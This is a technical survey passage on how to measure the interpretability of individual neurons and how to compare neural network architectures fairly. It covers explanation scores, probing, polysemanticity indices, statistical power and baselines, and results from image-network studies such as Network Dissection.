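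Huang and colleagues built a stricter test. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, then put these in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether that text fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron's explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years". It fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict the explanation's accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

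In these figures, any activation above zero counts as a firing, and recall might have been higher with a higher threshold. Some of the errors also come from the wording of the explanations. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell whether an explanation like "pizza and related food items" includes cheese.

Detection is a simpler way to score an explanation. A model reads the description and some held-out examples, and judges whether the neuron fires on each one. The score is the model's accuracy or its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The model doesn't have to guess exact activations, but the score still depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose the description "music" is tested on equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens, and none of the non-firing tokens concern music. If the firing tokens are the neuron's 20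 strongest, which all concern music, the accuracy is 100%. If they are a random sample of all its firings, only 5% of which concern music, the expected accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such metrics more generally. They took a neuron and its correct concept, then corrupted the concept's labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the labels at random, imitating a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, imitating a description that is too broad. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on ideal simulated neurons.

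For the music neuron, either kind of damage lowers the full correlation from 0.92 to about 0.65. If the score were computed from only five top tokens and five random ones, the 20 extra labels would have only about a 1% chance of affecting it.

Only five metrics passed: correlation over a uniform sample, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall on strong examples failed the extra-labels test for every neuron. Correlation over top-and-random samples also failed, as its score dropped noticeably for only 60% of real neurons. Most failures happened because the metric gives much weight to inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Neurons fire rarely, so such a metric barely changes when the labels do.

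In a second experiment, the team scored correct and incorrect explanations for neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Plain correlation was the most reliable at ranking the correct explanations highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while the top-and-random version scored 0.66. This is good evidence against scoring on top-heavy samples, although Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. For example, the music neuron has a high correlation even though its weak firings remain unexplained.

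A score also depends on how much work went into the explanation. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues use a language model to split a neuron's behaviour into several concepts and write an explanation for each. The model then repeatedly revises each explanation based on how well it predicts the neuron's activations. For the same neurons, revision raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.49 to 0.59 in one layer of Qwen3-4B. A gap of 0.1 between two architectures could therefore come from the explanations, unless the same language model wrote them and revised them to the same extent for both.

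### Predicting a concept from one neuron

The measures so far begin with a neuron and look for a concept. In k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the researcher begins with a concept and looks for neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set it out as follows. Collect tokens with the concept (*y* = 1) and without it (*y* = 0), and compute for each neuron *j* the difference in average activation:

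*dⱼ* = |mean(*hⱼ* | *y* = 1) − mean(*hⱼ* | *y* = 0)|

Researchers can train a logistic regression on only the *k* neurons with the largest *dⱼ* and report its F1 on held-out tokens. Herbst and colleagues used 58 concepts, up to 5,000 tokens for each, and values of *k* from 1 to 64. If F1 is about as high at *k* = 1 as at *k* = 64, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. If F1 rises steadily with *k*, the concept is spread over many neurons.

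The music neuron's *dⱼ* is 5.0 − 0.02, and any cut-off between 0.5 and 5.0 separates music from everything else, so its F1 is 1. This score correctly shows that some neuron detects music, but it doesn't measure what else the neuron does. Suppose the neuron also fired at 5.0 on 20 tokens about tax law. In a balanced set of 2,500 music tokens and 2,500 random others, about five would concern tax. The probe would misclassify those five as music, but its F1 would still be 0.999. So k-sparse probing can give a polysemantic neuron an almost perfect score.

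The selection step uses *dⱼ*, which depends on the scale of the activations, and that scale can change without affecting the network's output. At *k* = 1, the step can therefore choose a mediocre detector with large activations over a perfect one with small activations, unless all neurons are first put on a common scale.

Herbst and colleagues also report the best layer for each concept and, in networks that divide a layer into experts, the best expert. This gives an upper bound and describes the best neuron rather than a typical one. Choosing the best also favours networks with more candidates, which matters for the later comparison of experts with ordinary layers. If every candidate were equally good and each F1 had independent random error of about 0.02, the best score would be too high on average by roughly 0.035 with 16 layers and about 0.065 with 1,024 experts.

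### Indices of polysemanticity

Some researchers try to measure directly whether a neuron's examples fall into several groups. The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, starts from the 50 image patches that activate a channel most. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, turns each patch into a vector. A clustering algorithm then divides the vectors into between two and five groups, and the index multiplies three components:

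PSI = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*

*S* is the average silhouette, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is a patch's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. *Q* measures how closely the groups match the dataset's class labels. *D* is the gap between how well the best and second-best text labels match each group, which measures how clearly the group can be named. The hats mean that Gupta and Kumar compare each value with chance and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

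The chance values for *S* come from rotating all of the vectors together. A rotation preserves every distance, so it can't change the silhouettes, apart from small differences in how the clustering starts. *Ŝ* should then stay near 0.5 for every channel, whether or not its patches form tight groups, and the whole index could hardly exceed 0.5. The procedure as described therefore doesn't seem able to test for clustering. *D* has a smaller problem. Its best and second-best labels could be two wordings of the same concept, because the list of labels has six wordings for each of its 267 concepts.

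A low index is also ambiguous, because the channel may have one clear meaning, no discernible meaning, or groups that don't follow the class labels, such as dog faces and dog legs. Gupta and Kumar report higher values in the later layers of an image classifier, where one would expect activations to follow the class labels more closely anyway.

For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sort them into five clusters. A language model describes each cluster, and another model turns the descriptions *s₁* to *s₅* into vectors *τ₁* to *τ₅*. The score is the average, over the ten pairs, of the cosine similarity

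cos(*τᵢ*, *τⱼ*) = *τᵢ*·*τⱼ* / (‖*τᵢ*‖ ‖*τⱼ*‖)

A low average suggests that a neuron is polysemantic. Earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but it had clusters about quantities, opinions and grammatical articles.

PRISM would probably class the music neuron as polysemantic because it uses a wider range of examples. The top 1% of 10,000 tokens is 100 tokens, of which 20 concern music and 80 have nothing in common. The neuron looks monosemantic if only the top 20 examples are considered. PRISM's range is still too narrow for gated neurons, since it includes only positive activations.

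Kopf and colleagues also tested the accuracy of their descriptions by generating texts that fit a description and checking whether the neuron was more active on them than on random texts. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.64 for the single GPT-4 explanations. The average over all five was only 0.65, so much of the advantage may come from picking the best one. Kopf and colleagues used two kinds of score, AUC and a difference in mean activation, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that each fails one of their label tests.

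The number of groups is also partly a choice. PRISM always produces 5. *NeuronScope* finds about 5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between 2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. *SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, sets the number automatically for each neuron in an image model. Counts from different methods aren't comparable, and even counts from one method depend on how finely it divides a theme such as "music".

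### Changing the neuron's activation

A neuron could fire on exactly one concept and have no effect on what the network does with it. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. In ablation they replace it with zero or with its average, and measure the change in loss:

Δ = loss(neuron ablated) − loss(network unchanged)

In steering they set it to a high value and see whether the output shifts towards the concept.

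Ablating the music neuron could show how much its weak firings matter. If Δ is large on the 20 music tokens and close to zero on the other 380, one could reasonably treat the weak firings as noise. If Δ is also substantial on the other 380, "music" is a poor description of the neuron, even if its explanation score is high.

Huang and colleagues used a more specific test, the interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL processes a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", but with the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the output changes as predicted:

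output(*b*, with the neuron's activation from *s*) = output(*s*)

where *b* is the base sentence and *s* the source. They ran tests of this type on tasks with numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries, swapping groups of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations. On most tasks these groups had no more effect than random ones. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had much more. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that criterion accounted for about 80% of the effect. No task turned up in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

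This is strong evidence that the explanations didn't identify the neurons that matter for these tasks, but weaker evidence about whether any single neuron is monosemantic. If fifty neurons all detect years, replacing one would change nothing, even if each were perfectly interpretable.

Positive steering results can also be misleading. Steering a neuron far above its normal range may produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. And because a neuron has only one output vector, steering one that responds to both cats and cars pushes the network in the same direction whichever meaning the researcher had in mind.

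### Neurons that nobody can describe

A neuron may score badly on every description because it responds to one thing that people have no word for, like the entropy direction in the earlier example, so bad scores don't prove that it is polysemantic. Borowski and colleagues saw hints of this in InceptionV1. Some of the difficult channels seemed to match no human concept, and the team was often surprised that participants had chosen the right image. If people can predict a unit's responses but can't say how, they may lack a word for what it responds to.

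Sometimes a neuron seems uninterpretable because of a limitation in the model that writes or checks the explanation. Most of the mistakes that Huang and colleagues found in their generated test sentences involved properties such as spelling, because GPT-3.5 works with tokens and has no direct access to their letters. They had to check those cases with a short program. An automatic scorer could therefore rate a neuron that fires on words with a certain spelling as incoherent, even if the neuron is simple to describe in code.

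Successful prediction isn't enough to show that a neuron is coherent, because people can also predict when a channel that responds to both cats and cars will activate. The case is stronger if the examples that strongly activate the neuron form a continuum rather than separate groups, if this also holds on new datasets, and if the neuron affects the output in the same way for all of these examples. Someone who later learns the right concept should also find that one short description covers examples that had looked unrelated. Until someone finds such a description, "unexplained" is a more accurate label than "polysemantic", and a fair count lists unexplained and polysemantic neurons separately.

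The table below lists what each measure can show and gives its result for the music neuron. Each token counts as one example. The forced-choice result is hypothetical and assumes the same pattern of activations over images.

| Measure | Question it can answer | Music neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | What activates the neuron most? | Music, 20 out of 20 |
| Forced choice | Can people predict its extremes from examples? | Close to 100% |
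| Intersection over union | Do its firings match a labelled concept, at a stated threshold? | 1 for the top 0.2%, 0.05 for all firings |
| Simulation score | Does a description predict how strongly it fires? | 0.92 over the whole text |
| Detection score | Does a description separate firing from non-firing examples? | 100% on the strongest firings, 52.5% on random ones |
| k-sparse probing, *k* = 1 | Does any single neuron detect a given concept? | F1 of 1 |
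| PSI and PRISM | Do its strong examples fall into several groups? | Probably yes, if the range covers the top 1% |
| Ablation, steering and interchange | Does the network's output depend on the neuron in the way the description implies? | Activations alone can't settle it |

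## How to compare two architectures fairly

A comparison of two architectures can be wrong even when it uses a good measure of single neurons. If one network predicts worse, has more neurons or trained for less time than the other, any of these differences, rather than the architecture, could explain why its neurons are easier to describe. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations when they build the networks, and others when they choose the neurons and the baselines.

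### What to hold equal

Ideally, the two networks would differ only in the design choice under test. Researchers can set a network's width, parameter count, data and training length directly, but its held-out loss (its error on data it didn't train on) depends on all of these and the design. If the design choice affects the loss, two networks with identical settings will have different losses, and researchers can equalise the losses only by changing a setting.

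Matching two architectures on one setting can make it impossible to match them on another. A mixture-of-experts layer is split into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. With 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each, 8 of them active, the layer has 65,536 neurons but uses only 8,192 per token. A dense layer uses all its neurons on every token, so it can match either number but not both.

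| Held equal | Explanation this rules out | What may then differ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Readable neurons come at the cost of worse predictions | Width, parameters or training length |
| Neurons per layer | More neurons leave fewer features for each | Loss |
| Active parameters (those used on one token) | One network does more computation per token | Total parameters |
| Total parameters | One network has more room to store features | Active parameters |
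| Training data | The networks had different features to learn | Loss |
| Training length | One network is at an earlier stage of training | Loss |

Training length matters because interpretability can fall while a network improves. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human participants in the forced-choice test described earlier with software that compares images. When they trained an image classifier for 100 passes through its data, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then slowly declined as accuracy rose. An architecture that learns more slowly could therefore look more interpretable after the same amount of training.

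No single baseline can match a new design on everything, so it helps to train several. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) takes a language model in which only a few neurons can fire and compares it with dense models that match its loss or its width. If a new design's neurons are more interpretable than those of both baselines, neither worse predictions nor extra width can explain the difference. Researchers who compare existing models have less control. Herbst and colleagues matched mixtures of experts with dense models on active parameters, and used a pair of OLMo models to check the effect of total parameters. They took both models from the same family where they could, but models from different families probably also differ in data and training length.

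A researcher who can run only one baseline should usually match the two architectures on loss, because a network with interpretable neurons is of little use if it predicts badly. If the losses can't be matched exactly, researchers can train each architecture at several sizes, plot interpretability against loss, and compare the two curves at the same loss.

### Which neurons and which activations to sample

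The neurons should be a random sample from every layer, and each layer should be compared with layers at a similar depth in the other network. In image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that interpretability scores vary with a layer's depth, type and relative width, so sampling more late layers from one network than from the other could by itself create a difference in scores.

Some sampled neurons will be dead, meaning they never or almost never fire. Suppose 23% of architecture A's neurons are dead and 78% of the live ones are interpretable, while architecture B has no dead neurons and 70% are interpretable. A leads by 8 points among live neurons, but only 60% of all its neurons are both live and interpretable, so B leads by 10 points overall. Both percentages are legitimate, and a study should report them along with the number of dead neurons.

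The definition of a "dead" neuron also needs a threshold and a dataset. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina count a neuron as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. At that rate, collecting ten examples of a neuron firing takes about 10 million tokens. A neuron that detects Korean text may look dead on an English corpus.

The examples for each live neuron should cover its whole range of activation. The top 20 examples include every firing of a neuron that fires on 20 tokens, but only 5% of the firings of one that fires on 400. Using only the top 20 therefore leaves most of the frequently active neuron's behaviour untested, which could favour the architecture whose neurons fire more often.

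Sampling in proportion to activation is a common compromise. In SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, each description is based on ten windows of text around a unit's peaks and five drawn in proportion to activation below those peaks. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the description is then tested on two more windows of each kind and ten random ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina use ten active examples, drawn in proportion to activation, and ten inactive ones. For the music neuron from the previous section, a third of the active examples in such a draw would concern music, so the description "music" would have an expected accuracy of about 67%, compared with 100% on the strongest firings and 52.5% on a uniform sample.

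It would be more informative to sort each neuron's non-zero activations into bands from weak to strong, sample equally from each band, and report a score for each. Readers could then see whether an architecture's neurons are more interpretable at all activation strengths or only at the highest.

A model used to explain the neurons of both networks may be better at describing the kind of feature that one architecture tends to produce, even with the same prompt and number of examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposes scores that don't require written explanations, so the quality of explanations doesn't affect them.

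### How large a difference the sample can show

If a share *p₁* of *n₁* sampled neurons is interpretable in one network and a share *p₂* of *n₂* in the other, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂* )

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For example, if 33 of 60 neurons are interpretable in one network and 27 of 60 in the other, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −8 to +28, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a very large one.

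The table below assumes shares near 50%, where the error is largest. Its last column gives the true difference that a study would detect four times out of five, counting a difference as detected when the interval excludes zero.

| Neurons per model | Standard error | Smallest observed difference that excludes zero | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.1 points | 18 points | 25 points |
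| 240 | 4.6 points | 9 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many neurons. Labelling mistakes make small differences even harder to detect. If a judge correctly labels 80% of interpretable neurons and 80% of uninterpretable ones, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two architectures shrinks to 12.

Collecting more judgements per neuron doesn't make up for testing too few neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses, but they covered only 767 units in nine models, or about 85 per model. With 85 units per model, if about half the units in each of two models were interpretable, the difference between their shares would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant.

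Studies that average a score instead of counting neurons can often detect smaller differences. The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is √(*s₁*²/*n₁* + *s₂*²/*n₂*), where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of the scores and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of neurons. With 100 random neurons per model, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina report intervals of roughly ±0.05 around each average. These intervals are narrow enough to establish the gap of 0.26 between their sparse model and the dense model with the same loss, but too wide to establish a gap of 0.04.

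All of these errors reflect the sampling of neurons from particular trained networks. A second training run of the same architecture, from different random starting weights, might have a different share of interpretable neurons. If, for example, this share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two architectures with one run each would be at least 7 points, however many neurons one sampled. Five runs of each would reduce it to about 3. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained all their models with one shared random seed, so their intervals don't include this variation. It would have to be very large to explain a gap of 0.26, but it could explain a gap of 5 points in a study with one run of each architecture.

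### The best of many units

Best-unit scores, such as those Herbst and colleagues report for experts, favour the network with more units to choose from, even when the scores contain no random error. Suppose the unit scores in two architectures are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 32 units will on average score about 0.21 above the mean, and the best of 1,024 about 0.32 above it. The second architecture appears to lead by 0.11, even though its typical unit is no better.

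Comparing the best unit from each network favors the one with more units, since the best of 1,024 will usually score higher than the best of 32 even if the two designs are equally good. Testing the winners again on new data removes this advantage only if the units' scores differ just because of measurement error, in which case both winners' scores fall back to the mean. If the units really do differ, the best of 1,024 will usually still be better. That may be useful to someone who needs just one good detector, but it isn't evidence that the design makes neurons more interpretable. For a fair comparison, one can repeatedly draw 32 of the 1,024 units at random and take the best of each draw, or compare the medians of the two full sets.

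A gallery of a network's most interpretable neurons doesn't show how hard the others are to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 units with the highest interpretability scores in each of two image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, from those that people had not yet tested. These averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the 42 lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

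Testing many neurons for significance produces false discoveries. If 1,000 neurons have nothing to do with a concept, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found "significant" activity in a dead fish for this reason. It reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which some components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove such correlations.

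### Rotations, untrained networks and dictionaries

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure gives on a baseline where it should find nothing. For claims about neurons, the easiest baseline to run is the random rotation described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such baselines and notes that 20 random draws are enough for a test. If the real neurons score higher than all 20 rotations, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Rotated ReLU activations are almost never exactly zero, so one has to choose a threshold above which a coordinate counts as firing, for example one that makes the rotated coordinates fire as often as the neurons do.

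Each architecture needs its own baseline, because a change in design can also raise the score of meaningless units. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from a method for reading a transformer's intermediate states. The new method scored higher than the old one, but it also scored higher on randomly generated matrices, so the raw scores greatly overstated the improvement. A fair comparison uses each design's gain over its own baseline. This requires four samples instead of two, which increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.4 if the samples are of equal size.

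An untrained network of the same design is a harder baseline to beat. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings, and for the models before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word had a different vector every time it appeared.

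A language model described 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. Using only each description, it then judged whether highlighted tokens in new text had activated the entry. At the largest model size, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. At the smallest sizes, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

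Heap and colleagues also measured how an entry's activation is spread over different tokens. If *q_t* is the share of the total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *q_t* log₂ *q_t*

An entry that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. The random networks probably preserve each token's identity, and an entry that fires on the word *file* is easy to describe and check.

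A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also argues that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to explain. The commenter notes that all three random-network examples they looked at in the paper's appendix were single-token features. They also quote a 2023 random-weights test by Bricken and colleagues, who found many single-token features and others they could not make sense of. This explains the result without overturning it, and Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may well contain features that random ones lack.

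Heap and colleagues' finding matters when comparing architectures because a design that produces more single-token neurons could score higher without representing anything more abstract. They tested dictionary entries, so their result doesn't directly show how neurons behave. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of an untrained image network also scored well above chance. A study of neurons should therefore report the untrained network's score and the number of single-token neurons.

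Another kind of baseline is a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer of the ordinary network, which can show whether the readable features were already there but spread across neurons. If its dictionary entries score as high as the neurons of a redesigned network, the redesign may only have moved existing features onto single neurons. The dictionary's score needs its own baseline, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values while the rest learned as usual. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

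### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- **What counts as a neuron?** Check that the units come after an activation function, and that the percentage has the same denominator in both networks.
- **Which properties match?** If the losses differ, the more interpretable network may simply be the worse one.
- **How did the researchers choose the neurons?** Disregard galleries, and treat "best unit" results with suspicion if one network had more candidates.
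- **What happened to dead neurons?** Recalculate the share with them included.
- **Which activations did the score cover?** A score on the strongest examples says nothing about weaker firings.
- **Is the difference larger than the error?** With 60 neurons per model, ignore gaps in shares below about 18 points.
- **How many times did they train each architecture?** A small gap from a single run of each may not recur.
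- **What did the rotated basis and the untrained network score?** Compare the gains over these baselines, and look for a count of single-token neurons.
- **Did anyone try a dictionary on the ordinary network?** Without one, the study can't show that the redesign was necessary.

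## What comparisons of image networks found

Researchers have compared more architectures on images than on text. In most image networks the neurons are channels, each of which tests every position in the picture for one pattern. The main comparisons date from 2017 to 2024, and their results conflict on which designs have the most interpretable neurons.

### Counting concept detectors

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a dataset labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. They treated a channel as firing where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and counted it as a detector if its best intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled concept was above 0.04. A layer's score was its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

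This threshold is lenient. If a concept covers as much of the images as a channel's strongest activations do, only about 8% of those activations have to fall on the concept to give an IoU of 0.04. A channel that matches two concepts still counts as a detector for the better match, so being polysemantic doesn't lower its score. In GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), one channel that passed fires on both horses and dogs, and another on both jets and white ellipsoids. But Bau and colleagues found that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

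*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the last convolutional layer of four image classifiers, with separate versions of each trained on objects (ImageNet) and scenes (Places). ResNet-152 had individual neurons that detected the largest number of different visual concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. An extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), added DenseNet-161, which ranked second.

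Both studies suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the ranking doesn't follow depth closely. VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet, and ResNet-152 above DenseNet-161, despite having fewer layers. Width is another possible explanation, since a wider layer has more chances to cover different concepts. Suppose half of the channels in any layer detect something, and each of these picks one of 200 concepts at random. A layer with 256 channels, like AlexNet's, would then cover about 95 concepts, and one with 2,048, like ResNet's, would cover about 199. Judged by the number of concepts covered, the wider layer would appear twice as interpretable, although its typical channel is no more interpretable.

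Dividing by the number of channels instead favors narrow layers. In the same example, the narrow layer has 0.37 unique detectors per channel and the wide one only 0.10, because many channels in the wide layer detect the same concepts. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG had the highest ratio. Because VGG beats AlexNet and GoogLeNet on both the count and the ratio, its lead over them is better evidence of a real difference than ResNet's lead on the count alone.

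The training data and task also affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. AlexNet networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, since none of its inputs were in colour. Two architectures trained on different tasks could therefore differ in their detectors for reasons unrelated to their design.

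Network Dissection also works less well in early layers. For AlexNet channels that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of its labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of human-written labels in the fifth layer and 82% in the first. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, so a low count of interpretable channels there may reflect missing labels.

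### Rotating the basis

A high count would mean little if every direction in the layer were equally likely to match a concept. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units were no different from random combinations of units in this way. Bau and colleagues tested the idea on the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer. They applied a random rotation to the layer's output and counted the unique detectors among the new coordinates. The rotation preserved the layer's information but reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%.

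They also rotated the layer gradually, using *Q*^α for α between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, and *Q*^α turns each plane by the fraction α of that angle. If *Q* turns a plane by 90 degrees, *Q*^0.5 turns it by 45 degrees. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. If all directions were equally interpretable, the number would have stayed about the same.

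Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both networks lost many detectors. The researchers also checked that a network could learn from rotated features, by freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

These results are the clearest evidence that features in an image network line up with its channels. However, a fifth of the detectors survived the first test, so a raw count probably includes some chance matches. Both studies rotated only AlexNet, and a wider layer such as ResNet's might have more chance matches.

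The rotations gave another example of how the strongest examples can mislead. For a few concepts, such as heads, the image patches that most activated a random direction looked consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single channel's.

### Width, dropout and batch normalisation

AlexNet and ResNet differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which differences matter. Bau and colleagues also trained variants of AlexNet, which give better evidence about individual design choices.

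Network Dissection tested width by increasing AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels. It also removed the fully connected layers and averaged each channel over the image instead. The new network had many more unique detectors, and its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original's. Increasing the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. AlexNet may have been unable to separate more concepts, or detecting more may not have helped it classify scenes. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of width, because removing the fully connected layers could also have affected the channels. Zhou and colleagues later widened the second to fourth layers and found more unique detectors there too.

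Dropout switches off random units during training, so a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. AlexNet trained without dropout had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2% instead of 50.0%.

Batch normalisation had a larger effect. It subtracts a channel's average over a batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Adding it to every convolutional layer raised accuracy to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it "whitens" the activations, making it easier for training to rotate the axes. Full whitening would also remove correlations between channels, which batch normalisation doesn't do because it treats each channel separately.

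The drop in detectors is unlikely to be due to the random starting weights, because three ordinary AlexNets with different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. But AlexNet is only one architecture, and an old one. ResNet and DenseNet had the most unique detectors even though both use batch normalisation throughout. The result is therefore a reason to test normalisation in a new design rather than exclude it in advance.

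### Nine networks judged by people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used the forced-choice task, in which people pick which of two new images strongly activates a channel. It compared nine networks: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, four versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

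People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and the differences between networks were mostly too small to be statistically significant. Scores did not rise with network size, amount of training data or accuracy. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. A ResNet-50 with wider layers was not meaningfully easier to interpret than the standard one.

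The small sample of units could have hidden modest differences, and the task covered only the extremes of each unit's activations. For two ResNet-50 networks, the team repeated the task with less extreme test images. Scores dropped drastically even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, where only one image in a hundred activates the unit more. Units that did well on the easy version didn't necessarily do well on the harder ones, so the ranking of architectures on the easy version might not hold for ordinary activations.

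Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) point out another problem in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. If a channel's strongest images all show monkeys and its weakest show other things, a participant can pick the monkey without knowing what pattern the channel detects. To control for this, they chose weakly activating reference images from the same categories as the strong ones. For ResNet-50 neurons, the average score fell from 78.8% in their first experiment to 76.2% with this control. The drop is only slightly larger than the statistical error, and some of it may have occurred because the control drew on the 400 weakest images, while the first experiment drew on the weakest 20. They say the control removed only part of the problem.

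### An automated score for 835 networks

People are too expensive for a test of every unit, so Zimmermann and colleagues automated the forced choice. They used DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a test image *q* and a set of reference images *E*. For the strongly activating references *E*⁺ and the weakly activating ones *E*⁻, they compute

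Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

for both test images. The probability of choosing the correct image *q*⁺ over the wrong one *q*⁻ is then

*p* = σ((Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)) / 0.16), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The published formula multiplies by 0.16, which would limit *p* to about 0.66, far below the reported scores, so the actual calculation presumably divides by 0.16. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

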